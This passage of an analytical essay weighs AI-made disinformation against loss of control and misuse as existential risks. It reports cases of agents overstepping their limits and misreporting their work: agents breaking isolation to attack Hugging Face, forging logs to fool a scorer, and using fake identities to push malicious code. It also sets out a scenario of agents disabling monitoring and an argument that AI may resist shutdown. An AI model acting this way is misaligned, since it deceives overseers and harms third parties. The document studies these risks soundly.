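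The researchers warn that the kinds of harm grouped at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some experts focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. If one expert was thinking about fraud losses and another about the end of democracy, the average of their estimates is not the probability of either.

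The experts' comments suggest that this happened. One justified a high rating for false information by putting scam losses in Australia at around $10 billion a year and arguing that the worldwide total was far above the threshold. But scams are deliberate and have their own category in the study. The figure also looks much too high, since Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre counted about A$2 billion in losses for 2024. Another expert, also commenting on false information, described governments using it to stay in power and promote wars, which is deliberate too. For disinformation and influence, one expert had in mind deaths in the war in Ukraine, and another judged the risk by its effect on democratic norms.

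One of the sceptics argued that the extra harm is limited, because most people take in little information, know little about politics and already pick up falsehoods from television news. The respondent who saw no way to avoid catastrophic effects from a lack of consensus reality also argued that losing shared facts is a risk factor, because they hold together the "coordination mechanisms that prevent species-level catastrophes". Neither offered a way to measure the effect.

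The panel may also have been unusually worried, since some members had volunteered and 79% came from Europe or North America. The researchers note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do. The panel's percentages are best read as a measure of how concerned specialists are, and only as weak evidence of how often such outcomes will happen.

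### What worries AI researchers

In surveys, people who build and study AI rank false information even higher. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. According to DailyAI, deepfakes caused the most concern, with 86% of researchers concerned about them.

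The same people answered separate questions about extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, there were four versions, and the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad in three of them and 10% in the other. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

The survey did not ask what would cause extinction, so the two results together don't show that AI researchers regard deepfakes as the most likely route to it. A researcher might be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they are already humiliating people and will certainly get worse, yet think it absurd that they could wipe out humanity. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates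 Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions were "baseless speculation" and named no mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth finding out whether most researchers considered existential risk a concern. That is a fair defence of asking the question, but the answers still can't show how much of the 5% anyone would attribute to disinformation.

In September 2026 AI Impacts published a newer edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It reports a survey from 2024, so the respondents had not seen the large persuasion experiments of the next two years.

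Other surveys of researchers fit the same pattern. Tech Brew (2025) describes one from the summer of 2024 in which 77% of respondents were concerned about misinformation and fake news, making it the most common concern, ahead of the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). Only 9% thought that the risks of AI outnumbered its benefits, so most of those worried about misinformation were not pessimistic about AI in general. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether the extreme promises and threats in public debate reflect what researchers think. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a researcher who spent a summer reading thousands of survey responses concludes that the worries are "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction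 suggests.

The public seems to agree. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among 16 concerns, well above the other 13. Only 2.4% of participants were more worried about themselves than about society.

### Forecasts of mass death

Forecasting surveys cover a much narrower question, and disinformation is almost absent from the results. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament had separate questions about AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but none about disinformation. Participants who thought disinformation would make nuclear war more likely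 had to include that in their estimate for nuclear war.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published newer estimates from May and June 2026 in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Their estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

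| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters also considered a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050. They most often mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponization. Disinformation was not among the leading causes.

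These forecasts provide a check on the Delphi study. The forecasters thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by their probability for 2050 gives about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event from any AI cause that kills at least 50 people. The Delphi panel used a threshold of a million deaths, yet put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 12.8% for false information alone and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Multiplying medians is rough, but the gap is too wide for rounding to explain. The Delphi experts may have been thinking mostly of intangible harm, or of losses that accumulate over five years without any single event. If they weren't, one group is badly wrong about the next few years.

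Some of the forecasts concern harms that disinformation might contribute to. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more such cases pointed to surveillance, censorship and repression, which fits the earlier conclusion that a regime would need more than lies to stay in power. Deception appears most clearly in the cybercrime forecasts. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. With rapid AI progress, the median expert expects them to reach $70 billion in 2031, with deepfakes and personalised messages as major causes. Even fraud on that scale would not necessarily lead people to reject election results.

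### Global risk registers

More than 1,300 leaders and experts from business, government, universities and civil society rated the likely impact of 33 risks for the 2026 edition of the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report. They ranked "misinformation and disinformation" second over the next two years, behind confrontation between states through trade and other economic means. It had ranked first in the 2024 and 2025 editions. Over ten years it ranked fourth, behind three environmental risks and just ahead of "adverse outcomes of AI technologies".

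In its 2025 report, the Forum attributed the high ranking to the way false information erodes trust and deepens divisions within and between countries. Its survey covers false information from every source, whether or not anyone used AI. To qualify as a global risk, an event or condition has to affect a significant share of the world's population, economic output or natural resources, which is a much lower threshold than ending civilisation. The ranking was different when respondents to the same survey named the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and only about 7% chose misinformation and disinformation.

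| Survey | Separate question about false information? | Question about mass death or extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 2025 | Yes | Only as one of several ways to reach the top level of harm |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Yes, about concern | Yes, with no cause specified |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | No | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | No | Yes |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Yes, about impact | No |

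None of these surveys had respondents estimate the probability that disinformation will kill a tenth of humanity or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Experts do rank disinformation among the greatest threats when the measure is worry or expected harm over a few years, but nobody has shown that they rank it that high as an existential risk.

A board of scientists and security specialists sets the Doomsday Clock each year to express how close they think humanity is to destroying itself. The Clock is not based on a survey and does not give a probability. In January 2026 the board moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) warns that AI could supercharge disinformation and so undermine the "fact-based public discussions" needed to address nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.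 The Bulletin's longer *Disruptive technologies* also describes distorted information as an obstacle to dealing with those threats, and criticizes platforms for moderating less.

The board treats disinformation as a risk factor and has not adopted the stronger view of its member Herbert Lin. Its position has changed little, since MAHB, a Stanford-based network concerned with threats to civilisation, reproduces an earlier statement that called cyber-enabled information warfare a "threat multiplier". The 2026 statement ends with a list of actions that could turn the Clock back, which covers nuclear arms, biological threats, fossil fuels and military AI but not disinformation. The phrase "information armageddon" came from a guest speaker, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

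### How AI companies classify it

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk from their models would become intolerable. In their frameworks, the leading companies agree on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously, but they disagree about persuasion.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers. A model would have reached the "critical" level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium" for persuasion in 2024.

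On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks in its framework. The revised framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model must have a plausible and measurable way to cause the harm, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to forbid the use of its products for political manipulation, investigate influence operations and support standards for labelling AI-made content.

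The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable excludes most of the slow damage on Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway. A permanent epistemic collapse would meet the requirement, but OpenAI would then need a measurable route from one model to that outcome, and nobody has one. OpenAI's decision on persuasion reflects what a company can test in a model as well as how bad it thinks the harm would be, so it is not a finding that persuasion is harmless.

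Some of the Delphi experts reasoned similarly. One thought the panel overestimated what developers of general-purpose models could do about a polluted information ecosystem, and wanted to give more responsibility to deployers, the businesses that put models into products. Another noted that deployers choose the distribution channels, ranking and targeting. OpenAI, however, is both a developer and a deployer.

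Anthropic left persuasion out for another reason. In its October 2024 policy, the company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said nobody yet understood the capability well enough to make commitments about it.

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It listed it as a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could do severe harm unless extra safeguards are in place. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. DeepMind said the addition applied its research on how generative AI manipulates people. But it considers the threat slow-moving and thinks society has its own defences against it. The two companies may therefore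 disagree less than their lists suggest, since OpenAI treats slowness as one criterion for leaving a danger off its list, and DeepMind treats it as one reason for lighter precautions.

All these categories concern a model's ability to persuade people, which is only part of the disinformation problem. A forged recording can deceive people even if the model that made it has no skill at argument, and the liar's dividend doesn't require a persuasive model.

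### Official rules and proposals

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the companies' lists are too narrow. Their November 2024 first draft also defined the malicious uses it covered by what a model can do. After workshops with companies, officials and academics, they widened it to include damage that builds up as many systems come into use. They say that focusing narrowly on advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities neglects present dangers and lets the industry avoid responsibility for long-term effects such as the deterioration of democratic norms.

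They define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality or the economy, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Their three case studies are weapons of mass destruction, models that deceive their testers, and AI-generated misinformation, which is their example of a systemic risk. They concede that misinformation is "(arguably) not yet at an intolerable level". Its inclusion therefore means that it could become intolerable, not that it threatens human survival.

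The definition has the opposite fault to OpenAI's. Almost any widely used technology changes values and norms, and people will disagree about which changes are unwelcome. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing a model's effect with an appropriate baseline and setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. For pathogens, testers can compare what a novice achieves with and without the model. For misinformation, the baseline would have to be a society's level of trust and error without AI, which researchers have hardly begun to measure.

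The European Union gives manipulation more weight. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, specifies four systemic risks that makers of the most capable models have to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The stated reason for including it is that such abilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. The AI Act itself lists harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content among its examples of systemic risk.

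The Code lists manipulation alongside loss of control but does not state that the two are equally dangerous. Under European law, a risk can be systemic if it threatens rights or elections, even if it does not threaten humanity's survival. OpenAI has signed the Code and so agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe, although its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected a restriction early cited Article 93 and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model,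 which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had already arrived.

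## How the claim compares with loss of control and misuse

To count among the worst dangers from AI, disinformation needs an argument that matches those for loss of control and misuse. Both of those arguments can be written as a series of premises, like Herbert Lin's argument about information warfare, and each has its own weak premises.

### The argument for loss of control

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

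1. People can affordably build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. (65%)
2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and use them. (80%)
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. (40%)
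4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. (95%)

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Someone who now regards the first two premises as certain but keeps his other figures would get almost 10%.

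Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well may try to get money, computers or influence to help with its task, even if it does not hate anyone. It may also try to stop people from switching it off, since it could not finish the task afterwards. Carlsmith contrasts this with an accident at a nuclear plant. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but, unlike a power-seeking system, it does not work against the people trying to contain it.

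Supporters of the argument often add that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI might control the fate of humans. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Humans will also shape much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did not steer human evolution.

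His lowest figures are for premises 3 and 5. Premise 3 would be false if developers found reasonably easy ways to give AI systems safe goals, and premise 5 would be false if people noticed and corrected the early failures. Everyone would presumably notice a trillion-dollar disaster, so for premise 5 to hold, the systems would by then have to be too capable, numerous or useful for people to stop.

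### The argument for misuse

Misuse doesn't require a disobedient machine, because the AI does what its user asks. The argument can take the form of five premises:

1. AI gives many more people the ability to make a dangerous pathogen or carry out a devastating cyberattack.
2. Some of those people want to cause mass death.
3. At least one of them gets past the safeguards and the remaining practical obstacles.
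4. Medicine, security and government fail to contain the attack, and a very large number of people die.
5. Humanity dies out or never recovers.

The first four premises lead to a global catastrophe, and only the fifth makes it existential.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* explains the first premise by saying that AI removes bottlenecks, so one motivated person might do what used to require a team of experts and a lot of money. Bales describes the biological version, in which a language model advises a group that could not otherwise have made a weapon. Such weapons then spread to more states or to terrorists. They could also leak by accident from a laboratory or a store, causing mass death that nobody intended.

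Wider access matters because very few people would want to use such a weapon. Suppose 10,000 people can make one, and each year one in a million of them tries. That would average one attempt a century. If AI raised the number of capable people to a million, the average would be one attempt a year, even though nobody had become more violent. These numbers are invented, and the second case assumes an enormous increase in access.

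Cyberattacks are less likely than pathogens to cause mass death, because pathogens spread by themselves and broken computers can often be repaired. Bales cites the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A cyberattack would have to do far more damage to threaten civilisation, for example by cutting off electricity to whole continents for months.

Even a terrible pandemic might not satisfy the last premise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, so an argument that humanity would go extinct has to explain why intervention and adaptation would fail everywhere, leaving no survivors. An isolated island might escape a virus that killed most people on the mainland.

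### Cause, speed and permanence

| | Disinformation | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm | Propagandists, platforms that reward them, and growing distrust of good sources | AI systems that act against their operators' wishes | People who use AI to make pathogens or attack computers |
| Speed | Years or decades | Disputed; anything from days to decades | Hours for a cyberattack, weeks or months for an epidemic |
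| End state | Fragmentation, or uniform belief under one power | Humanity permanently without power, or extinct | Mass death, possibly the collapse of civilisation |
| Route to permanence | A regime that prevents recovery, or repeated breakdowns | AI systems that defeat every attempt to regain control | Extinction, or too few survivors to rebuild |
| Warning signs | Fewer people accept court rulings, official statistics and election results | Agents evade limits, hide their actions or take access nobody gave them | Novices succeed at dangerous laboratory work; attacks fail narrowly |
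| What would reduce the risk | Institutions that check evidence, and rules for platforms | Safer training, monitoring, limits on access, reliable ways to shut systems down | Safeguards on models, control of materials, vaccines, better computer security |

The arguments differ most in why the catastrophe would be permanent. If people lost control of AI as Carlsmith describes, the permanence would need little further explanation, because something more capable than people would be working to prevent their recovery. A virus doesn't deliberately prevent recovery, and survivors can develop immunity or a vaccine. Propagandists do work against recovery, but their aims conflict, and to silence all the others, one of them would need police and armies as well as disinformation.

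Most of the doubt about loss of control is about whether it will happen at all, while much of the doubt about disinformation is about whether the damage would last. This difference doesn't make loss of control more probable than disinformation or misuse.

The warning signs for these risks also differ in how much they help. For disinformation, trust declines slowly enough for people to respond, but politics, economic trouble and real misconduct by officials can cause the same decline. For misuse, a successful biological attack would be unmistakable, but it might come too late to serve as a warning. For loss of control, the warnings depend on people detecting misbehaviour by AI systems, and a more capable system might hide its behaviour better.

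### How good the evidence is

Disinformation has a longer real-world record than loss of control or misuse, and vaccine refusal shows that it can contribute to deaths. But nobody has observed a society lose its ability to settle facts because of AI-made falsehoods, so the claim that the damage will build up to a collapse, spread across the world and last is an extrapolation. Many attempts at disinformation have produced no collapse, which is slight evidence against the claim.

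#### Loss of control

Until recently, the case for loss of control was mostly theoretical. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people give them, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which AI agents had to break into software, but faults in the test made many of the tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

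The agents were mostly looking for clues about the test's automated scorer so they could trick it into passing them. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

The incident supports an important part of Carlsmith's argument, that AI systems may take access nobody gave them because it helps with an ordinary goal. It provides much less evidence about the later premises. The goal was a passing score, the damage was far below $1 trillion, and activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left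 much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), drew a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that compared with known incidents from six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Those earlier incidents typically involved a single agent cheating on a test, for example by editing it. She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then disable the monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually take over the company's work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

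Some readers of Cotra's post were not convinced. One listed ways AI might seize power, such as robots, nuclear weapons or a biological agent, and thought most would not be available within six months. But Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the hidden operation, not the takeover. Another reader suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks. That is compatible with Carlsmith's argument, in which power is a means to some other goal. But the scope of the goal matters, because an agent that is only trying to pass a test has little reason to seize power.

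"More than 50% of the way" is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the full distance. It is still extrapolation to say that agents would sustain such an effort for months, hide it from determined human investigators, and turn access to computers into lasting power over people.

#### Misuse

The best experiment on biological misuse produced fairly reassuring results for older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use leading AI models, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

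Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), far too few to show a difference in either direction. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and usually got further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

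The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Laboratory work depends partly on skills that are hard to learn from text. If AI made each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, attempts in the invented example above would come about every 71 years instead of every 100. This is far smaller than the hundredfold increase that the example assumed.

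Other results are more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a person can have a good plan and still lack the skill to carry it out. The trial's models also date from mid-2025. Newer ones may give better advice, and repeating the trial with them would show whether they do. Even if novices succeeded, the claim that one of them would release a pathogen that nobody could contain would still be an extrapolation.

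The evidence about cyberattacks is stronger. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported an estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models had exceeded that trend.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took control of their target in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a typical successful run by the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

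The test was in some ways easier for the models than a real attack would be. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a network configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI, however, regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

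Attackers already use AI outside such tests. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. To cause mass death, an attacker would have to disable something that millions of people need to survive and keep it disabled despite attempts at repair. No known AI-assisted attack has done this.

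Researchers can reduce the uncertainty about misuse and loss of control by giving new models harder tests. They can't test for epistemic collapse this way, because it is a condition of a whole society and might take decades to develop. The evidence about misuse and loss of control will therefore probably improve faster, whether it strengthens or weakens the case for those risks. If disinformation then looks less dangerous by comparison, part of the reason may be that it is harder to study.

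### When an AI system does the deceiving

Disinformation, loss of control and misuse overlap because deception can help people or AI systems gain power. Carlsmith lists persuasion and manipulation among the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous. A system that people wanted to switch off might invent evidence that switching it off would be a disaster. Human attackers who had started an epidemic could spread false medical advice while it lasted.

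A British test in July 2026 produced a small real example. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models had access to the open internet. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

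AISI stresses that the conditions were unusual. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and in some runs a faulty instruction implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI also can't be sure how far the agent treated the situation as fictional. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

Whether this counts as disinformation depends on whether a machine can intend to deceive. The fake identities could work only if the maintainer believed they were real, which is close enough to intent for practical purposes. But the purpose of the deception was to get one person to approve one piece of code, and it did not threaten a society's ability to settle questions of fact.

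The incident fits best as an early warning of loss of control, since the main failure was that an agent acted beyond its authority. It was not full loss of control, because people regained control quickly. The remedies support this classification. AISI plans to restrict internet access and monitor its tests as they run, which could have stopped the agent before it contacted anyone, whereas labels on AI-made videos or rules for social media feeds would have made no difference.

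The incident is still relevant to disinformation because it shows what the technology can do. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms of false personas could create the appearance of wide agreement, and this agent used the same trick on a small scale without being told to. A propagandist could presumably get a similar model to do the same if the safeguards failed. However, one careful maintainer was enough to defeat this attempt.

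Some cases would be harder to classify. For example, an AI system might spread false stories to millions of people to prevent a government from shutting it down. Better control of AI and better public information would both reduce the danger, so an analyst should be careful to count the risk only once.

#### False records inside an AI company

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident learned another kind of deception, making the record of their work show one command while they ran another. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the ones it noticed looked like small tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that the entries were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But human investigators used the same records, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful forgeries.

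The people who oversee AI systems depend on records of what those systems have done, much as voters depend on recordings of politicians. If the records become unreliable, a company may be unable to determine what its own systems have done, even while the public can still reliably tell what is true in general. The company would need independent checks, such as logs that the AI agents cannot access.

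Public disinformation could also help an AI system gain power indirectly by weakening society, which Bales claims would make a takeover easier. People would create the falsehoods and the AI system would benefit, the reverse of the British case.

### Does existential language distract from present harms?

Researchers who study AI's dangers have long been split into two camps, one concerned with existential risk and the other with social harms such as discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. Kasirzadeh gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google to speak about AI's dangers. In a 2023 interview, he said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of AI's social harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Some in the second camp reply that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already harming.

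Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were in any case more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

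This is good evidence that the public can worry about both at once, but weaker evidence about institutions, which have fixed budgets and limited time. A parliamentary committee that spends its only AI hearing of the year on extinction can't spend the same hours on forged pornography. The experiments also tested headlines about catastrophic AI in general, so they don't show what happens when somebody calls disinformation an existential threat.

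Calling disinformation an existential risk might draw more attention to a present harm, because disinformation belongs to the debates about both. But that attention could go to the wrong part of the problem. An official who fears the end of shared reality might fund research on deepfake detection and overlook a local newspaper that is about to close.

### Does alarm about disinformation lower trust?

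Warnings about disinformation can add to the harm they describe. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, report an American experiment in which alarming messages about disinformation made people less satisfied with democracy and more willing to accept restrictions on speech. Satisfaction with democracy is only loosely related to trust in courts or scientists, so the experiment is not direct evidence that such messages damage a society's shared ability to work out what is true.

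*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It reports experiments in which 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw fact-checks, tips for spotting falsehoods or news coverage of misinformation. All three made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones.

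Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what share of the stories people see are false. Suppose someone reads 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and a warning lowers belief in each false story by 20 percentage points and in each true story by only 2. On average, the reader avoids one false belief and loses 1.9 true ones. If half the stories were false, the reader would avoid ten false beliefs and lose one true one. A warning that helps when forged reports are common may therefore do harm in an ordinary week, when few stories are false.

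The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether the effects of such warnings last or add up. They may fade, as the effects of persuasive chatbots mostly do. But even an accurate warning can do harm if it leaves people with the impression that everything is fake, because that increases the liar's dividend.

People who warn about disinformation have a particular reason not to exaggerate, because exaggeration could damage the public trust that they are partly trying to protect. Warnings about loss of control hardly have this problem, since telling people that an AI system might evade its operators does not make the system any better at evading them. Warnings about pathogens carry a different danger, because too much detail could help an attacker.

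### Would a wider definition unite researchers or dilute the term?

Kasirzadeh thinks her accumulative pathway can reconcile the two camps, because on that pathway social harms can be early stages of an existential catastrophe. Researchers who study propaganda and those who study pandemics would then be working on parts of the same problem. They could, for example, jointly model how the spread of a false rumour and the response to an epidemic interact.

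But her explanation of the divide suggests that a new definition would resolve only part of it. She traces the divide partly to different ideas of what AI is, since work on existential risk has concentrated on agents that pursue goals, while work on social harms covers a wider range of systems. She also traces it to differences in values. Many prominent writers on existential risk accept longtermism or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, while some researchers on social harms regard these views as mistaken or irrelevant. These researchers could accept that propaganda might contribute to an existential catastrophe and still refuse to judge its importance by its effects on the distant future.

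A wide definition also has the same weakness as the risk-factor claim, since nearly every serious social harm would qualify. If three departments asked a finance minister for money and all called their problems existential, the word would not help her choose between them. She would have to ask how likely each harm was to become permanent, which is the main test under a narrower definition.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that sustained AI-powered disinformation campaigns might cause democratic institutions to fail by breaking down people's shared sense of what is real. It classes this risk as catastrophic rather than existential because societies could generally recover.

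Researchers can cooperate without sharing a label. Both camps would benefit if AI companies had to report serious incidents and give outsiders access to their data. A log showing how a group of agents coordinated would be as useful to someone looking for a propaganda network as to someone investigating rogue AI.
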